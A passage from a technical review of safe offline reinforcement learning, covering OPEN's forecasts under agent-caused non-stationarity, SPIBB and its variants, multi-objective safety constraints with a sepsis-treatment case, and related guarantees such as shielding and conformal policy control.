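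*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates active change with a robot that does a job once a day. Its return is 8 if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors, which lowers later returns for both.

Suppose each day of running lowers all later returns by 1%. Over 100 days, a robot that always walks earns 800, and one that always runs earns about 634. After 23 days of running, the robot earns 7.94 by running the next day, less than the 8 it would have earned if it had always walked. But because its motors are worn, it would earn only 6.35 by walking that day.

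A method built for passive change treats the decline as the result of outside causes. Each day it correctly forecasts that running will beat walking the next day, so it keeps choosing to run. SPIN's safety test would not prevent this. If the test compares both policies on the same worn robot, running is never worse than walking, so the guarantee can hold in every episode while the total return falls.

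### How OPEN separates the agent's effect

OPEN, the algorithm Chandak and colleagues propose, forecasts the total performance of a policy π over a number of future episodes, whether the environment's changes are passive, active or both. It assumes that the environment may change but the rule for how performance changes is fixed. More exactly, the probability of each value of ρ(π, i + 1) depends only on ρ(π, i) and the policy that ran in episode i. In the example, running always multiplies the next day's performance by 0.99, and walking always leaves it unchanged.

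This assumption allows performance to jump, as long as the jumps follow a pattern. It fails for a motor that wears out with no visible effect until it breaks, because past performance doesn't show that a failure is coming. One past value may not be enough for a forecast. In a cycle, for example, the same value occurs on the way up and on the way down, so OPEN can use several past values.

OPEN has to estimate how performance changes while π is in use, from data that other policies collected. Suppose the robot ran on a random 80% of past days, and its owner wants to know how it would do if it always walked. Importance sampling gives an estimate ρ̂ᵢ of the reward the robot would have received by walking on day i. These estimates fall by an average of 0.8% a day because the robot wears down on the days it runs, although walking causes no wear.

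OPEN therefore applies importance sampling a second time. It multiplies ρ̂ᵢ₊₁ by wᵢ, the importance weight of the episode before. With Mᵢ as the environment in episode i,

E[ wᵢ · ρ̂ᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ ] = E_π[ ρ(π, i + 1) | ρ(π, i) ].

The left side is an average over data from the old policies, and the right side is the expected next performance if π had run in episode i. In the example, wᵢ is 1 / 0.2 = 5 after a day of walking and 0 after a day of running, so only changes that followed walking count, and the false decline disappears. This weighting increases the variance because the robot walked on both days in only 4% of consecutive pairs, and each of these pairs gets a weight of 25.

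### Noisy inputs and the previous estimate

The next step is a regression of wᵢ · ρ̂ᵢ₊₁ on the performance in episode i. Suppose the rule is linear, so that the expected next performance is θ times the current one. The true current performance is unknown, and using the noisy estimate ρ̂ᵢ in its place makes the coefficient too small, even with unlimited data. The coefficient approaches

θ · S / (S + N),

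where S is the average squared performance and N is the average variance of the noise. With S = 4 and N = 12, it shrinks to a quarter of its true value. A policy with a steady performance of 2 would get a forecast of 0.5 for the next episode and 0.125 for the one after.

Economists correct this kind of bias with an instrument, a variable that is correlated with the input but not with the noise in it. OPEN uses the previous estimate, ρ̂ᵢ₋₁. It is usually correlated with ρ̂ᵢ because performance tends to carry over between episodes. Chandak and colleagues proved that it is uncorrelated with the noise in ρ̂ᵢ, even though the episodes themselves depend on each other. OPEN predicts ρ̂ᵢ from ρ̂ᵢ₋₁ and uses this smoother prediction as the input. In the linear case the coefficient becomes

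θ̂ = Σ ρ̂ᵢ₋₁ · wᵢ · ρ̂ᵢ₊₁ / Σ ρ̂ᵢ₋₁ · ρ̂ᵢ.

The denominator multiplies estimates from different episodes, so their noise averages out. For the steady policy, the products average 4, while the squares of single estimates average 16. As the number of episodes grows, θ̂ converges to θ. If consecutive estimates are barely correlated, the denominator is close to zero and θ̂ is very unreliable.

The researchers found the previous estimate too noisy to work well in practice. In their experiments, they used the observed return and a less variable importance-sampling estimate as instruments, with values from the past 400 episodes. The convergence proof covers only one past value.

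### Forecasts without a confidence bound

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four problems:

- The walking and running robot.
- A version of Mountain Car in which fast driving weakens the engine.
- The diabetes simulation, where the change is purely passive.
- The dispatch of four air ambulances in a conflict region, where outside events change the number of emergencies and heavy use slows the ambulances down.

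The experiments compared OPEN with a version of Prognosticator, an importance-sampling average over all past episodes, and the same kind of average over only the latest 400. Each algorithm used 2,000 past episodes to forecast the next 200. There were 30 trials for each setting.

When the environment changed, OPEN's forecasts generally had less bias and a smaller squared error than the others. The robot mostly walked under the policy that produced its past data, and OPEN correctly forecast a faster decline under a policy that made it run more often. When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's squared error was sometimes still large because of the variance in its forecasts.

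OPEN also did better than Prognosticator on the diabetes simulation, although Prognosticator was designed for passive change. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's Fourier basis, which misses the trend if it has too few terms and extrapolates badly if it has too many. SPIN uses the same kind of basis. Too many terms would tend to widen its intervals, but too few could produce a narrow interval around a wrong forecast.

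OPEN gives only a point forecast, with no confidence interval, and Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. SPIN's coverage theorem can't supply the missing interval, because it requires independent episodes, and under active change each episode depends on the one before. Users may therefore have to choose between confidence intervals that assume a stationary environment and a forecast without a confidence interval.

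## Keeping to the baseline policy where data are scarce

HCPI, SPIN and OPEN all use importance sampling, which becomes unreliable when the new policy often chooses actions that the old one rarely tried. SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping) excludes such policies from the search. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) develops the method for a stationary MDP with a finite number of states. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline policy, not resampling.

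### Counts instead of weights

SPIBB works in four steps:

1. Count how often each action occurs in each state in the data.
2. Build a model of the environment from the observed transition frequencies and average rewards.
3. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ visits as uncertain, where N∧ is a threshold the user chooses.
4. Find the policy that performs best in the model, among those that give every uncertain pair the same probability as the baseline does.

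Suppose a patient's record contains 100 meals before which blood sugar was high. With N∧ = 20, only the large dose is uncertain.

| Dose | Times tried | Estimated return | Baseline | Ordinary algorithm | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 40 | 3 | 40% | 0% | 90% |
| Large | 10 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 10% |

An ordinary algorithm would always give the large dose, based on data from ten meals. SPIBB leaves that dose at 10% and moves the rest of the probability to the better of the other two doses. The estimated return rises from 2.7 to 3.2. The large dose contributes 0.1 × 5 to both figures, so an error in its estimate doesn't affect the difference between them. If its true return were −20, the gain in this state would still be 0.5.

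Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can lower the probability of an uncertain action but not raise it. If the estimate for the large dose were 1, this variant would drop the dose entirely. The variant did better than the original in most of their experiments, but it has no safety theorem because the error in the estimate no longer cancels.

### How much loss the theorem permits

With probability at least 1 − α, SPIBB's policy π satisfies ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ, where

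ζ = (4·Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln(2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| / α) ) − G.

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Vmax is the largest absolute value that an expected return can take. G is the estimated gain, meaning the new policy's performance in the model minus the baseline's. Since both policies treat uncertain pairs alike, the proof needs the model to be accurate only for the other pairs. The factor 2^|S| comes from bounding the model's error for every possible set of next states at once.

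The main experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner, so Vmax is 1. The baseline's performance is 0.4 and the best possible is 0.6. With N∧ = 20 and α = 0.1, the logarithm is about 24.9 and the first term of ζ is about 126. The new policy cannot lose more than 0.4, so the theorem does not exclude any possible loss. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 32 million visits to each state-action pair whose probability SPIBB may change.

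*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) gives a tighter bound from later work that does not have the factor 2^|S|. For the same grid, this bound lowers the first term from 126 to about 62, which is still far too large.

In practice, SPIBB was much safer than its theorem implies. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each data size and looked at the worst 1% of runs. With N∧ = 20, SPIBB's average over these runs did not fall below the baseline. The ordinary algorithm often produced disastrous policies, even from large data sets, because it relied on estimates for actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. HCPI was nearly safe but improved less. Its reported results used the best-performing setting, α = 0.9, which permits a worse policy 90% of the time. They therefore do not show how HCPI compares at a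 cautious setting.

SPIBB's caution is a disadvantage when the baseline is poor. On random MDPs with a baseline only slightly better than random choice, the ordinary algorithm did better than SPIBB with small data sets. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Exact states almost never recur in this task, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contain. The theorem does not cover this version. Without SPIBB, the network did much worse than the baseline. With SPIBB, it beat the baseline on average, and with a threshold of 8 or more it also beat it in the worst 10% of runs.

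### Which proofs hold

A fixed threshold treats 19 visits as worthless and 20 as sufficient. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget for change in each state s:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε.

The error e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so changes to rarely tried actions use up more of the budget. If the MDP in the dosing example has 25 states and three actions, and α = 0.1, one of the paper's error formulas gives about 0.54, 0.60 and 1.21 for the small, medium and large doses. With ε = 0.1, this method, called Soft-SPIBB, would move about 5.7 percentage points of probability from the small dose to the large one.

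Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) accepted the proof for the original SPIBB but showed in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* that Soft-SPIBB lacks a valid one. Soft-SPIBB's main safety theorem assumes that the average error at the next step is less than 1/γ times the error at the current step. If one action leads to n final states with equal probability, each final state gets about 1/n of the visits, so its error is about √n times as large. With two final states the ratio is about 1.41, which breaks the assumption whenever γ is above about 0.71. On the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues used, Scholl and colleagues found no case with γ above 0.6 where the assumption held throughout.

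A second theorem by Nadjahi and colleagues limits the loss to ε·Vmax/(1 − γ) if, in every state, the new policy's actions are at least as good on average as the baseline's, according to the model. Soft-SPIBB guarantees this condition only if it stops after one round of improvement. Scholl and colleagues added the condition to the algorithm. They also replaced the model's estimates with averages of recorded returns, because they did not see how Hoeffding's inequality could apply to estimates from a model. Their proof assumes that the returns recorded for each state-action pair are independent.

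They then used a simulation to check whether the valid guarantees were useful. It has 25 states and five actions, and a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over. The baseline's performance was 29.5 and the best possible was 43.1. By their formula, the original SPIBB needs about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair to limit the loss to 8 at α = 0.05, although the paper gives 1.83 million. They left the original SPIBB out of the test because it would have returned the baseline.

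The corrected Soft-SPIBB guaranteed a performance of 21.5. With a million steps of data, the worst 1% of its runs averaged 32.1. That average rose to 35.4 with the same kind of variance-based inequality as HCPI's exact bound. The guarantee held in all 10,000 runs, which suggests that it is too loose.

### SPIBB compared with HCPI and SPIN

| | SPIBB | HCPI | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the guarantee | Visits to each state-action pair | Weighted returns | Trend in weighted returns |
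| Needs a finite set of Markov states | Yes | No | No |
| Permitted loss | Up to ζ | None below the required level | None in the performance trend |
| Effect of longer episodes | Data needs grow polynomially | Data needs can grow exponentially | Data needs can grow exponentially |
| Effect of drift | Counts mix old and new transitions | Average mixes old and new returns | Forecast follows a smooth trend |
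| Holds for a finite record | Yes, but often too loose to use | Yes, with the exact bound | No, only in the limit |

A state is Markov if it contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. SPIBB needs Markov states because it pools the data from all visits to a state. If the record leaves out exercise, for example, the same blood sugar reading can represent two situations in which a dose has different effects. Importance sampling avoids this problem if the action probabilities are correct, because the environment's probabilities cancel out no matter what they depend on.

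Laroche and colleagues describe HCPI's bounds as frequentist and SPIBB's as Bayesian. The Seldonian requirement is frequentist because its probability is taken over data sets. A Bayesian guarantee fixes the data and limits the probability that the true environment is one where the policy is bad, which is closer to what a doctor with a single record wants to know. But it requires prior probabilities for the possible environments, and SPIBB's theorem specifies none. The theorem's proof limits how often random data produce an inaccurate model, so the theorem can also be read as frequentist.

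The permitted loss makes the two guarantees hard to compare directly. HCPI rejects a candidate policy that might fall below the required level, whereas SPIBB always returns a policy, which may be the baseline itself. A user who accepts no loss could deploy SPIBB's policy only when ζ is zero or less. On the 5 × 5 grid, this would require an estimated gain of 126, but no policy can gain more than 1.

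SPIBB has a clear advantage over importance sampling when episodes are long. If Vmax stays the same, raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes both 1/(1 − γ) and the first term of ζ five times as large, which 25 times as many visits per pair would offset. With importance sampling, ten more steps like those in the earlier example can multiply the largest weight by about a million.

When the environment drifts, a state-action pair can have a high count and still have a wrong estimate. Suppose the medium dose brought blood sugar back to target after 80% of 500 meals early in the record, but after only 40% of 500 later ones. The model's estimate is 60%, which is wrong for both periods, even though the pair's 1,000 visits far exceed a threshold of 20. Counting only recent meals would reduce the error, but more pairs would then fall below the threshold. Drift does less harm when it changes the effect of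 an uncertain action (one below the threshold), because the new policy chooses that action as often as the baseline does in that state.

### No loss on any of several objectives

Thomas, who worked on HCPI, and Laroche, who worked on SPIBB, collaborated on Multi-Objective SPIBB. The user gives a weight to each of several rewards, and the algorithm maximizes the weighted sum. With probability at least 1 − α, the new policy must also fall no more than a permitted amount below the baseline on every reward. A weighted sum alone could hide harm, since a gain of 5 in one reward and a loss of 3 in another add up to an improvement of 2.

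Satija and colleagues combined the Soft-SPIBB budget with a requirement that, in every state, the new policy's actions be at least as good on average as the baseline's for each reward, according to the model. They also built a multi-objective version of HCPI, which tests each of d rewards by importance sampling with a failure probability of α/d.

The methods were compared on 100 random 10 × 10 grid worlds with α = 0.1. One reward was for reaching the goal quickly and the other for staying out of pits. The tests used 10 to 2,000 recorded episodes and 12 combinations of reward weights and baseline quality. Maximizing the weighted sum alone often made at least one reward worse, however much data there was. Adding only the condition on each reward still failed often when data were scarce. Both safe methods kept the violation rate below 10% at every data size. With tuned settings, Multi-Objective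 SPIBB improved on the baseline more than the HCPI version did with the same data.

The theorem does not explain these low violation rates. It limits the loss on each reward to ε·vmax/(1 − γ), where vmax is the largest absolute expected return. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, a setting used in the experiment, the limit is 10·vmax. Two policies can differ by at most 2·vmax, so this bound excludes no possible result. Even ε = 0.01 allows a loss of vmax. Removing the budget raised the violation rate when data were scarce, so the budget clearly helped, but the evidence for its safety comes from these grid worlds rather than the theorem. Scholl and colleagues' doubt about model-based estimates may also apply to this theorem.

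### Treating sepsis

Satija and colleagues also applied the method to intensive-care records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the treatments into 25 actions. Each action combined one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The other was −10 for each treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times to patients in the same state.

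In 722 of the states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor. A policy that maximized survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these states, with a large dose in 295. A multi-objective policy with equal weights recommended a vasopressor in 93 of them, with a large dose in 47.

SPIBB probably does not explain this difference, because the second policy's objective included the penalty for rare treatments and the first policy's did not. Maximizing the same weighted sum without any safety constraint gave an estimated survival return of 87.2, compared with 86.8 for Multi-Objective SPIBB and 64.8 for the doctors. Removing only the Soft-SPIBB budget left every reported score the same, so the budget seems to have had little or no effect here.

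The constraints mattered more when survival was the only goal. The unconstrained policy had an estimated survival return of 97.7 but doubled the penalty for rare treatments. Multi-Objective SPIBB kept the penalty at the doctors' level but raised the survival return only to 66.1.

All these returns are off-policy estimates from past records, and no patient was treated under any of the policies. The estimates may be biased if doctors gave vasopressors because of symptoms missing from the records. The 750 groups may also not be Markov states. Satija and colleagues warn against taking the results to mean that the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

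### Using less data and protecting against a bad baseline

Pooling the counts of state-action pairs that behave alike can reduce the amount of data SPIBB needs. Engelen and colleagues assume that the user knows which transitions have the same unknown probabilities, for example that a robot is equally likely to slip on every square of a floor. On a grid world and a game of rock-paper-scissors, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100. However, an error in a pooled estimate affects many pairs at once, and some of the worst runs fell below the baseline. In rock-paper-scissors, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits suppressed this effect.

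SPIBB also copies the baseline's mistakes. If the baseline occasionally gives a dangerous dose, SPIBB may keep giving it because the data contain too few examples to justify a change. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield, which blocks actions whose risk of reaching an unsafe state is too high under the most pessimistic model consistent with the data. The user must know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. On four test problems, shielding generally improved both average and worst-case performance when data were scarce. The improvement guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, which may perform worse than the original.

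*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin et al., 2026) combines SPIBB's fallback with HCPI's test on held-out data. Its algorithm follows the baseline when several nearly optimal policies would choose different treatments. It covers a single choice between two treatments, and assumes that every patient had a real chance of receiving either one and that the record includes everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. In simulations with α = 0.05, its violation rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more patients, it found improvements more often than two versions of HCPI, but with 500 or fewer, a simpler method with the same kind of test did better.

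Another kind of guarantee limits average harm instead of the chance of deploying a bad policy. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start from a policy known to be safe and limit the factor by which the new policy can raise any action's probability. With a limit of 2, the probability of the large insulin dose could rise from 10% to at most 20%. The method uses data from the safe policy to choose a limit that keeps the expected loss below a level set by the user. In a biomolecular design task, moderate limits also improved the results, because the algorithm tried fewer designs that could not work.

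This guarantee holds on average over data sets. Suppose the loss is 1 when an action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and the user sets the level at 5%. The method could then deploy a policy that breaks the rule half the time for one data set in ten, and policies that never break it for the rest. A Seldonian algorithm with α = 0.05 and the same 5% limit on rule-breaking could not do this, because it can deploy a policy that exceeds the limit for at most 5% of data sets.
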